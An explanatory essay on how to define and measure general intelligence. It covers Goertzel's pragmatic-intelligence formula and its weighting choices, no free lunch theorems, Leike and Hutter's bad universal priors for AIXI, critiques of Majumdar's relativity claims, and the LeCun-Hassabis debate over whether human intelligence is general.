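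Goertzel calls the resulting measure *pragmatic general intelligence*:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g,μ) × τ(g,μ,|T|) × V(π,μ,g,T)

- Π, the Greek capital pi, is the score of agent π.
- ν (nu) is the weight of environment μ.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of goal g in that environment. Kicking a ball between two posts might have a high weight on a football pitch and almost none in a library.
- τ (tau) is 1 if the length of the period T suits the goal, and 0 if it doesn't. A few minutes suit boiling an egg, and a few years suit learning the violin.
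- V is the total reward the agent can expect if it pursues goal g in environment μ during period T.
- Σ means "add up over every combination of environment, goal and period".

The weights are probabilities, so the score is roughly the agent's average success at goals and environments drawn at random with those probabilities. Goertzel adds that the definition applies only where the sum is finite.

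This formula has no separate term for the requirement that goals and environments be complex. Goertzel writes that ν and γ gauge the complexity, but the formula doesn't require them to give more weight to complex environments than to simple ones. It matches the original wording only if the chosen weights increase with the amount of pattern.

### How the weights produce either reading

For the universal-benchmark reading, one sets ν to Legg and Hutter's weights, 2^(−K(μ)), and in each environment puts all of γ's weight on a single goal, collecting the rewards that the environment already gives. The result is very close to the Legg-Hutter score, with two differences. First, Legg and Hutter's weights add up to less than 1, while Goertzel's are probabilities and add up to 1. Rescaling the weights multiplies every agent's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Second, Legg and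 Hutter count rewards forever, while Goertzel counts them over finite periods. If one counts a single period that starts at the first round, a long enough period brings an agent's score as close to the Legg-Hutter score as one likes, because total rewards never exceed 1 and so the rewards left after the period shrink toward zero as it gets longer.

Under the human-benchmark reading, only the environments people act in and the goals they pursue there have any weight. An intermediate position would also give a little weight to other environments and goals.

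A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose there are only three environments, with one goal in each. A and B are simple games, and C is a more complicated environment where people spend most of their time. Agent P is good at C and mediocre at the games, while agent R is good at the games and almost useless at C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity (K) | 3 | 5 | 10 |
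| Universal weight, 2^(−K) | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| Human-centered weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| P's success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R's success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With the universal weights, R scores 0.9/8 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.131. P scores about 0.079, and its excellent result in C contributes less than 0.001 of that. With the human-centered weights, P scores 0.025 + 0.025 + 0.81 = 0.86, and R scores 0.165.

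The agents are the same in both calculations, but C has about 0.6 percent of the total weight in one and 90 percent in the other. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, P overtakes R once C has about 24 percent, well short of 90. The example gives human surroundings more weight than the universal weighting really would, because a program that simulates a real kitchen or office would be far longer than 10 bits.

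### Whether resources should count

Goertzel also defines an *efficient* version of the measure, which divides each result by the resources the agent used to get it. He combines computing time, memory and energy into a single number, Q. Because Q can vary, the formula multiplies each term by η(Q)/Q, where η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units, and sums over the possible values of Q.

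Suppose P always uses 20 units and R always uses 1. Under the human-centered weights, P's efficient score is 0.86/20 = 0.043, while R's is still 0.165. R now scores higher, even though it can hardly do anything in the environment that has 90 percent of the weight.

This seems to reward low resource use too much. A third agent that achieved 0.01 in every environment, using 0.02 units, would score 0.5, higher than both P and R. An alternative Goertzel mentions avoids this problem by treating success and low resource use as separate objectives and comparing agents on each. P would then be more capable and R would use fewer resources, so neither would rank above the other overall.

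Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't include resource limits. They were responding to definitions like Ray Kurzweil's, in which intelligence is the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent is already subject to them, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone found a way to compute without limits, it would be wrong to deny that a machine with incredible performance was intelligent just because it used that method. They also write that people don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used.

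Pei Wang makes scarcity central to intelligence, defining it in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". His book *A General Theory of Intelligence* has a version closer to Goertzel's, in which an intelligent system achieves its goals despite insufficient knowledge and resources.

One of Wang's reasons is that the definition should exclude things nobody considers intelligent. Wang points out that a program that sorts a list does a kind of mental work well, but most people wouldn't call it intelligent. It follows fixed steps that are sure to work. A person facing the same problem twice may solve it differently the second time, having learned something in between. Wang thinks intelligence is this ability to learn from experience when one doesn't have the knowledge or time to be sure of the answer.

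*Structure of Intelligence* objects to defining intelligence as adaptation on the grounds that cockroaches are probably better adapted to their environment than we are. Wang's definition mostly avoids this objection because it covers only adaptation from an individual's own experience, and cockroaches owe their success mainly to evolution.

Wang also rejects the suggestion that researchers should solve an idealized problem first, with plenty of knowledge and computing power, and add the limits later. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he accepts that scientists often do well to take problems one at a time. But he thinks the various shortages are aspects of a single problem, so solving them separately won't work.

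The two sides disagree most sharply over AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so by Wang's definition it doesn't seem to be intelligent at all.

*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, accepts much of the definition but argues that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role. This would bring the definition closer to how people talk about clever animals and human experts. The suggestion seems right. If two systems faced the same shortages and both learned from experience, one could still solve far more problems than the other, and most people would want a definition of intelligence to distinguish them.

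Legg and Hutter have the better argument about measurement. A real agent's results already reflect its limits, and dividing those results by the resources used can rank a nearly useless agent first. But Wang is probably right that intelligence is hard to build because resources are scarce. Goertzel made a similar point in 2002, when he wrote that with almost unlimited memory and processing, AI would take only a few hundred lines of code. The program would search every possible program up to some huge size and pick a short one that would have achieved its goals in the past.

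Limited resources also affect the choice between the two readings. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that every real system is better at some things than at others because only so much information processing fits into a given space and time. People are much smarter in three dimensions than in 17, for example. A totally general intelligence is therefore "a fiction", though perhaps a useful one in mathematics. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), also by Goertzel, adds that humans are probably not the best possible even at pursuing their own goals in their own environment. If so, a machine could far outscore people even on a scale with purely human weights.

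### Breadth as a separate measure

A high score on Goertzel's main measure doesn't guarantee that an agent is general. For example, P gets 94 percent of its human-weighted score from C alone. In 2010 Goertzel proposed a separate measure of generality, meant to rigorously distinguish general AI from narrow AI. The 2021 review calls this measure *intellectual breadth* and says it is largely independent of how capable an agent is.

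To calculate an agent's breadth, one multiplies its efficient result in each environment by that environment's weight, then finds each environment's share of the total. Breadth is the *entropy* of these shares, which measures how evenly the total is spread across environments. It is 0 bits if one environment contributes everything, and about 1.58 bits if three contribute equally.

Under the human-centered weights, P's shares are about 3, 3 and 94 percent, which gives a breadth of 0.38 bits. R's shares are about 27, 18 and 55 percent, which gives 1.44 bits. Each agent uses the same amount of resources everywhere, so resources don't affect the shares. R is therefore broader than P, even though it is the weaker agent. The weaker agent is also broader under the universal weights, where P scores lower than R but has a breadth of 0.80 bits, compared with 0.60 for R.

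It makes sense that a weak agent can be broad, but it is strange that the entropy formula rates R as far broader than an agent that succeeds perfectly in all three environments. Under the human-centered weights, the perfect agent's shares are the same as the weights, 5, 5 and 90 percent, so its breadth is only 0.57 bits. R's breadth is higher because R fails in C, and R would lose breadth if it got better at C and stayed the same elsewhere.

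So the measure doesn't yet serve Goertzel's purpose, at least when the weights are very unequal. Comparing an agent's shares with the weights might fix this, because an agent that was equally good everywhere would then count as fully general, whatever the weights were.

### Where the goals come from

All of these measures assume that someone gives the agent its goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, David Weinbaum (Weaver) and Viktoras Veitas object to this assumption in both Goertzel's definition and Legg and Hutter's, which they think agree on the fundamentals. They argue that setting a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, with finding or forming the problems to be solved. They use the term *open-ended intelligence* for the process in which an agent, its goals and its understanding of the world take shape together. They point out that babies learn to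 talk even though nothing they say at first is clear.

They also consider a possible fix. If a mixture of all computable environments can stand in for "any environment", perhaps a "universal goal" could stand in for any goal. They dismiss this as absurd because any actions that served some goals would frustrate others. That objection applies to a single goal that combines all the others, but Goertzel's formula doesn't need one. It scores the agent on one goal at a time and averages the results, so an agent can do well at both turning left and turning right without having to do both at once.

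The point about finding problems is harder to answer. Suppose a chemist notices an odd residue in a flask and decides to find out what it is. If the chemist's goal was to make discoveries, the decision can count toward intelligence under Goertzel's formula, because choosing good questions leads to more discoveries. But the formula provides no way to assess the choice to pursue discoveries instead of something else.

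Goertzel anticipated this in 1993. He wrote that one might call it unfair to assume the function A is given, since each system may develop its own. But then, he argued, someone has to say what it means to develop such a function intelligently, and "one inevitably arrives at a value judgement". This seems correct, and it means open-ended intelligence faces the same difficulty, because without some standard we cannot tell an agent that forms good goals from one that forms silly ones. Chen treats the matter as unresolved. One proposal equates an AI system's intelligence with how accurately it predicts, and Chen asks whether prediction would still amount to achieving goals if the system had many different goals or created new ones for itself.

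Weinbaum and Veitas also complain that the standard definition doesn't describe environments containing other agents well. It treats the environment as something with fixed behaviour that the agent gradually discovers, but two agents may meet without knowing each other's goals, and those goals may change as they interact. Weinbaum and Veitas allow that Goertzel may have had such cases in mind when he wrote of "complex environments".

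Goertzel has since moved much closer to their view. He and Monroe write approvingly of the idea that intelligence is less about achieving known goals than about changing oneself to understand the world in new ways, which includes finding new goals. The 2021 review says that no number or list of numbers can capture intelligence in general. It treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect of intelligence, alongside what Goertzel calls joy (patterns that persist), growth (new patterns) and choice.

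The review also says that people should neither understand nor build real general intelligences as simple maximizers of a single utility function, meaning one rule that scores every outcome. Goertzel suggests that early AGI systems should pursue several objectives at once, including concrete ones like human survival and safety. He expects that an advanced system would need to revise its own code and goals. This doesn't make the formula for pragmatic general intelligence wrong, but it does mean that Goertzel no longer thinks the formula measures the whole of intelligence.

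### Does an open weighting answer the question?

Leaving the weights open makes some disagreements clearer. People who rank P and R in opposite orders may agree about every test result and differ only over how much C should count. Without the formula, they might spend a long time arguing about which agent is "really" intelligent. The formula also allows compromises, such as a measure that mostly counts human goals but gives some credit for unfamiliar ones.

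However, the formula can't produce a score until someone supplies the weights, and almost any agent can come out ahead if the weights favor something it does best. If all the weight is on chess, Deep Blue had more pragmatic general intelligence than nearly everyone alive in 1997. A claim that a system scores highly therefore means very little without the weights. Two people could accept Goertzel's definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine is generally intelligent, because one has human weights in mind and the other has universal ones. The definition is best understood as a common format for stating what one means by general intelligence.

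Goertzel and Monroe acknowledge part of this, calling it a weakness that the result always depends on who defines the measure of complexity. They say the details stop mattering at a large enough scale, but real intelligence always works at a medium scale. They also suggest that much of intelligence may consist of working out the right language for describing the world and the right way to measure complexity, and that the rest is just "mathematical crunching". If that's true, the user of the formula has to supply something that the agent should have to work out.

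Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, also suggests choosing the weights by judging how simple a goal or environment is by how easily agents with bodies could communicate it within their community. "Bring me the red cup" would be very simple, because one agent can point to the cup while another watches. The digits of pi might be harder to communicate, even though a short program can print them. Goertzel wanted to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism", and the proposal falls between the two readings. It favours the kind of life humans lead but would apply equally to a group of sociable robots. However, it is one choice among many, and someone interested in agents without bodies or companions would have little reason to accept it.

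The 2010 paper takes a more empirical approach and describes how to estimate its measures by observing a real system in a real environment. One could also try to estimate human weights from the tests that people take. Such data could show which goals people or machines pursue, and how often, but we would still have to choose whether to define general intelligence by those goals.

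## Theorems that limit any definition covering all environments

Counting every problem equally would avoid having to choose weights. But a theorem from 1997 shows that every method would then get the same average score, so clever methods would do no better than random ones.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search, in which someone looks for a good option by checking options from a finite list one at a time, without knowing their values in advance. For example, a drug company might test mixtures of chemicals. A *problem* assigns a value to every option, and a *method* is a rule for picking the next option, given everything seen so far. Wolpert and Macready count only checks of new options, so a method loses nothing by revisiting old ones.

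Their theorem covers any two methods, a₁ and a₂:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

- f is a problem, and Σ means "add up over every possible problem".
- P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a sees the values d, in that order, in its first m checks on problem f.

If all problems are equally likely, every method has the same chance of obtaining any given sequence of values. Any score that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for every method.

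Three boxes are enough to show this. Each box is empty (0) or holds a coin (1), which gives eight possible arrangements, and a player may open two boxes. With Method A, the player opens the first box and then the second. Method B is based on the assumption that coins tend to be next to each other. The player opens the third box, then the second if the third holds a coin, or the first if it doesn't.

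| Arrangement | Coins A finds | Coins B finds |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The methods tie because what is in the opened boxes gives the player no information about the unopened ones. Whatever the player has found so far, any given unopened box holds a coin in half of the arrangements that are still possible.

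A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on the rest. In 010 and 101, where coins and gaps alternate, B finds one coin in total and A finds two. In the other six arrangements, B finds seven and A finds six. Wolpert and Macready point out that hill climbing, a common way to look for a high value by moving towards higher ones, does no better than moving towards lower ones when averaged over all problems.

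### What unequal weights change

Legg and Hutter's answer to this theorem, that their weights aren't equal, is true but incomplete. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that methods can tie even when the weights are unequal. Suppose coins are rare, so that arrangements with one coin are more likely than arrangements with two. If 001, 010 and 100 are still as likely as each other, and so are 011, 101 and 110, all methods still tie. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that methods tie on every possible score if and only if problems that contain the same values in a different order are equally likely.

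Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that weighting by simplicity breaks that condition. For example, if a row of boxes holds a single coin, "the coin is in box 1" has a short program however long the row is. But a million boxes outnumber the programs shorter than 19 bits, so for some positions the shortest program must have at least 19 bits. In a long enough row, then, two arrangements with the same contents have different weights, and some methods do better than others.

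The advantage is small. Every arrangement with a single coin is fairly simple, because a program only has to specify the coin's position, which takes about 20 bits for a million boxes. But if the coin is equally likely to be anywhere, finding it takes about 500,000 openings on average, whatever the method. Single-coin problems keep at least some fixed share of the total weight as the row gets longer, so the expected number of openings grows in proportion to its length. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since the proportion may be tiny and may differ a lot between methods. They still conclude that simplicity alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is to search. This matters for the Legg-Hutter score, which gives simple environments the most weight whether or not they are easy.

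Wolpert argues more generally that a method's expected performance depends on how well it does on each problem and how probable each problem is. It is high when the method does well on the more probable problems. The simplicity weights are one choice of these probabilities, and Wolpert says that people who claim to have refuted the no free lunch theorems with them have simply assumed a preference for short programs. If we average over all possible weightings instead, the methods tie again.

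Everitt and colleagues defend the preference by arguing that, if some unknown computer program generated the problem, treating all programs alike is more natural than treating all problems alike. They add that picking a program by coin tosses leads back to the simplicity weights. The assumption about an unknown program seems reasonable, but many other weightings would also favour problems with some structure.

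The no free lunch theorem only rules out being general without assumptions about which environments matter most, so it doesn't favour either definition of general intelligence. People who use a human benchmark assume that human tasks matter most, and Legg and Hutter assume that simple environments do.

### The language that measures simplicity

The simplicity weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Theorists fix the language by choosing a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that runs the programs.

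For some purposes, the choice of language hardly matters. Switching languages changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For a system that only predicts a sequence, the switch adds at most a fixed number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such bound holds for agents that act.

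A simplified version of one of their constructions works in Legg and Hutter's original formula. Suppose that AIXI, using an ordinary language, first chooses "up". We can then define a new language in which the one-bit program 0 stands for an environment that gives the full reward of 1 if the first action is anything except "up", and otherwise never gives any reward. Every ordinary program still works in the new language with a 1 in front of it.

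The trick environment now has a weight of 1/2, and every other environment has half its old weight. The original AIXI gets no reward in the trick environment, so it scores below 1/2. An agent that starts with "down" and then repeats one action forever scores at least 1/2, so a single extra bit is enough to rank a nearly useless agent above AIXI. By giving the trick environment more weight, Leike and Hutter push AIXI's score as close to 0 as they like while the best possible score approaches 1.

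An AIXI that used the new language itself would choose "down" and come first again. But a bad language can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour. Leike and Hutter call their main example the *dogmatic prior*:

1. Pick any rule that a program can follow, such as "always press the left button".
2. Add an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent obeys the rule, but never gives another reward once the agent breaks it.
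3. Give this environment 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture.

AIXI is now about 99 percent sure that pressing the right button would end all reward. If the maximum total reward is 1, it expects less than 0.01 from pressing right, so it presses left whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never finds out that its belief about the right button is false, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions for an agent that always presses left.

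In a game of predicting bits, for example, AIXI does worse than a coin toss if its language is built around a rule that gets a third of them right. (An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because later punishments don't deter it.) Measured with an ordinary language, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can get almost the lowest possible score. Conversely, any agent that a program can run, even one that does nothing, scores very close to the maximum under some language.

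Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for agents with a fixed lifetime. It uses a programming language in which every program starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. All strings are equally likely, so no action is better than any other, and every agent gets the top score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops the time-limited version of AIXI from acting.

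Leike and Hutter prove that dropping the weights leaves no agent better than another, where "better" means doing at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that, once their actions diverge, rewards one of them forever and the other never.

### How far the remedies go

The obvious remedy is to find a language that is natural in some objective sense. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to do this by giving reference machines higher probability if other machines can simulate them easily, but no stable set of such probabilities exists.

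A more modest rule requires short translators, in both directions, between the chosen language and a standard one. Leike and Hutter calculated how long the translators would be for their bad languages. The rule works well against the indifference prior, because an agent lifetime of a million rounds would make one translator about a million bits long. It works less well against the dogmatic prior. With the numbers above, one translator needs only 7 bits, and the length of the other depends partly on how complicated the favoured rule is. "Always press left" is very simple, so the limit on translator length would have to be strict to exclude a language that favours it. Leike and Hutter also point out that somebody still has to choose the standard language.

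Other researchers changed the agent so that it explores more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely each now seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. Another agent, BayesExp, eventually does as well on average as its situation allows, whatever the language, but it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This guarantee is also weak, because an agent that has walked into an inescapable trap can meet it by making the best of the trap. Exploration also doesn't stop the score from depending on the language.

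Legg and Hutter knew that the language could affect the ranking, but they expected the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They may be right, since Leike and Hutter designed their languages to distort the ranking. But nobody has proved it, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. This weakens one of the main reasons for preferring the universal-benchmark reading. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute number that didn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but anyone who chooses a language is indirectly choosing which tasks count. A list of human tasks is no less arbitrary, but readers can see what is on it.

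### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* tries to show that *every* definition has this problem. In his framework, an agent can only be an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. Given those four things, it must meet nine requirements:

- *Breadth*: it does well enough on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution.
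- *Adaptivity*: it gets there after limited practice on each task.
- *Transfer*: experience with earlier tasks improves its results on new ones.
- *Compositionality*: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them combined.
- *Robustness*: permitted changes to a task rarely hurt its performance much.
- It must also pursue high-level goals, benefit from tools, know how likely it is to succeed, and obey constraints.

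Majumdar draws three conclusions that go well beyond what the proofs support: there is no absolute notion of AGI, no system can certify its own generality, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks.

The proof that generality is relative uses one task that an agent does well and one that it does badly. It puts each task in its own distribution and sets the pass marks between the agent's two results, so the agent passes under one distribution and fails under the other. This mostly shows that an agent's results depend on which tasks it is tested on. The proof also lets an agent count as general because of a single task, which the breadth requirement was supposed to prevent, and it includes no check of whether experience or tools improve the agent's results.

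Another theorem is that, if there are finitely many tasks, an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions of tasks equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar takes this to mean that no standard can be independent of the distribution, but the theorem implies that reaching the pass mark on every task is such a standard. It is well defined, though it may be too demanding for any real system.

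In the *fragility* theorem, Majumdar claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can stop an agent from being an AGI. The proof replaces some of the tasks with one that the agent fails, and it works only if the replaced share is larger than the failure rate that the breadth requirement tolerates. If the requirement tolerates a 5 percent failure rate and the agent fails 1 percent of the tasks, replacing 2 percent of them can't push its failure rate above 3 percent, so it still passes. Arbitrarily small changes can disqualify only an agent whose failure rate is already at the limit.

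A related theorem holds that an agent isn't robust if a permitted change hurts its performance on any nonzero share of tasks. The last step of the proof is valid only if the robustness requirement allows no failures. If the requirement allows failures on 5 percent of tasks, an agent can still meet it when a change hurts performance on 1 percent.

Another theorem, about transfer, limits the gap between an agent's average on its practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution. The less the agent's training depends on the particular practice tasks it saw, the smaller the gap. This is a standard result, but Majumdar interprets it backwards. He says that when the dependence is weak, good practice results can't show that the agent will do well on new tasks. In fact they can, because weak dependence makes the gap small. The theorem also doesn't cover transfer to a different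 family of tasks, although his abstract claims that it does.

The *undecidability* result relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. Under this theorem, no program can always determine whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget of computing and time. For example, no general method can determine whether a program will ever print "1", but running it for 100 steps is enough to find out whether it prints "1" within 100 steps.

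For the same reason, if every task ends after a fixed number of rounds, a checker could in principle run the agent on enough tasks to cover 99.9 percent of the distribution. This would give the agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Only agents within 0.001 of the pass mark could stay undecided. The checking might take impossibly long, but Majumdar describes a different obstacle.

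Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that is right about *every* program. Computer scientists can still prove things about a particular program, and often do. So the theorem doesn't rule out that a self-improving AI system could establish that its next version is more general.

Anyone who calls a system generally intelligent should still state which tasks count and how much each one counts, which is Majumdar's central demand. Goertzel's formula already requires this, and the demand can be justified without any of these theorems.

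### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions that cover all computable tasks as infeasible. They cite the no free lunch theorems and argue that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks without the amount for each approaching zero. A system that concentrates its energy on a finite number of tasks will therefore outperform it.

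This is right if the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose a system has to learn the answers to a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. Each answer takes up memory and gives no information about the others. In a mathematical sense, most tasks are like this. Of all possible lists of a million answers, fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the list itself.

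But the argument fails when one method works for many tasks. A child who learns long multiplication can multiply any two whole numbers with a single procedure. Averaged over the infinitely many possible multiplications, the effort of learning it is zero. This is not a problem, because the child learns the method only once and then needs a little effort for each multiplication that actually comes up.

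Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal requires methods shared across tasks. They want AI that learns new skills quickly, and they call the space of possible skills "effectively unbounded". If finite energy ruled out competence over an unbounded range of tasks, it would rule out their goal too. Limiting the goal to useful tasks, as they do, would help only if there were few enough to learn each one separately.

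They acknowledge that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they are concerned about *negative transfer*, where tasks compete for a model's capacity or pull its training in conflicting directions. They also point out that some large models send each query to a specialized subset of their parameters, so even a broad system is partly a collection of specialists. These points are a good reason to expect a protein-folding specialist to beat a system of the same size that also folds laundry, but they don't show that the broader system would be bad at either task.

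A universal average also doesn't require equal effort on every task. A system could spend half its effort on the environment with the most weight, a quarter on the next, and so on, so that every environment gets some. Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result for their version of the score, which gives later rewards less weight. A finite table of what AIXI would do in the early rounds can score as close to AIXI as one likes, if it covers enough rounds. In theory, then, a machine with finite resources can get almost the highest possible score.

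The table is impractical. With ten possible observations per round, a table covering 20 rounds would need more than 10¹⁹ entries, and no program can compute the right entries for tables of every length.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, about the time it takes to do a task after learning how. They note that even standard planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect competence across arbitrary environments to take little computation. In the example of the coin in a million boxes, one method, opening the boxes in order, works on every problem of this kind and takes almost no effort to learn, but it still requires opening half a million boxes on average.

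## Whether human intelligence is general: arguments and experiments on people

People are the usual example of general intelligence, but some researchers deny that human intelligence is general. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this publicly in December 2025.

The dispute began when Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized. He said people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". He had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

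Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he wrote that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. LeCun answered more fully two months later, in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and others.

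Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Goldfeder and colleagues use "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, but they take Hassabis to mean by "general intelligence" the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They say people have neither. The human-benchmark reading doesn't require either one. Hassabis's own definition of AGI covers only the cognitive tasks that humans can do, so his claim about learning anything computable goes well beyond what that definition requires.

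### Chess

LeCun says of human chess, "We suck". A chess program searches a branching tree of possible moves and replies, and he says that people lack the speed and memory to do this well. Goldfeder and colleagues apply the argument to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other people, because the best computers easily beat him and writing a program that can do so is no longer very hard.

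They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, like walking, and do well at things people find hard, like chess. They say this is because evolution made us good at what survival required. A task can therefore feel hard to us without requiring much computation.

Hassabis answered that Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move, so nobody should expect perfect play. He was more impressed that people invented chess, science and the 747 using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

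The chess argument shows that it is possible to play far better than the best human, but it doesn't show that people can do only a narrow range of things. Someone who speaks twelve languages imperfectly still has a wide range. Chess is also an odd example of a human blind spot, because people invented the game, know they are bad at it, and built the machines that beat them. The argument does count against the idea that people can reach a very high level at anything with enough practice, since Carlsen has practised for decades and machines still play far better than he does.

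A different problem with Hassabis's examples is that they show what people can do together with tools, while most definitions of intelligence describe an individual agent. Thousands of engineers designed the 747, using computers, wind tunnels and several centuries of written science. If tools count, people are also far better at chess, because they can consult a chess program.

### The space of possible functions

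LeCun's side also has an argument based on counting functions, which are rules that give an output for every input. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of the possible functions.

The number of possible rules for sorting pictures grows very quickly with the size of the picture. A strip of three squares, each black or white, can show eight pictures. A rule that sorts them into "yes" and "no" has to pick an answer for each one, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A grid of ten by ten squares has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, which is about 10³⁰, and the number of rules is 2 raised to that power. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits could represent at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ of these rules. Written as a decimal, that share of the total would begin with more than 10²⁹ zeros.

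This is correct, but it is equally true of every computer anyone has built or will build, so it can't show that people are more specialized than machines. Also, almost all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers, which have almost no effect on a Legg-Hutter score.

Some simple rules do give people trouble. "Say yes if the number of black squares is odd" takes a line or two of code, but nobody can glance at a grid with 47 black squares and see that the number is odd. Human eyesight does seem to be specialized in the way LeCun describes. But anyone who can count will get the right answer in a minute or so, because people can also follow a procedure step by step. Hassabis's argument about Turing machines depends on this ability.

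### Approximate Turing machines

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine whose table is written on their tape. A system with this ability is *Turing-complete*. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper is Turing-complete, because anyone patient enough can follow the table by hand. Brains and computers are "approximate" Turing machines because their memory is finite.

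So an ordinary person could in principle beat Carlsen by working through a chess program by hand. Suppose the program examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each. One second of the program's computation would then take the person almost two years without sleep.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply in this way. They think it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but say it wouldn't matter if brains were. People have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", and they feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

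Their reply seems right about what people can achieve in practice. Hassabis's argument also has a gap, because being able to carry out a program does not imply being able to learn one. A Turing-complete system can follow any instructions it gets. A programmable calculator with enough memory can do that, though it learns nothing by itself. Someone could load it with a program that tries every other program in turn until one fits the data, and with unlimited time this would discover a great many rules. But if that makes a system general, a calculator is about as general as a brain. The interesting difference between them is how much each can learn in the time it has.

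The argument still works against the claim that people could never do some computable tasks, however much time they had, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not need a claim that strong. A circuit that can only add numbers has this kind of limit, since it can never sort a list. If people can follow any program, they are limited only by time, memory and attention. "Specialized" can refer to either kind of limit, and LeCun's examples are mostly evidence of the second.

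### Generality as a matter of degree

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, take a position between the two. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer yes but say that generality comes in degrees. A falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles deep, but each would die in the other's habitat. People have flown faster and dived deeper in machines they designed, though their ancestors rarely built anything more complicated than a spear.

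Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that people aren't universal, and they also use chess as the example. But they think people are immensely more general than Deep Blue. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, falls somewhere in between. A variant of its algorithm later broke records at chess, and the same algorithm could learn Atari video games, but it still couldn't fetch milk from the shop.

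They suggest judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorizes the routes to the shops and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on the routes she knows, but Beth can also find her way to new places, avoid traffic and perhaps even design streets for another town.

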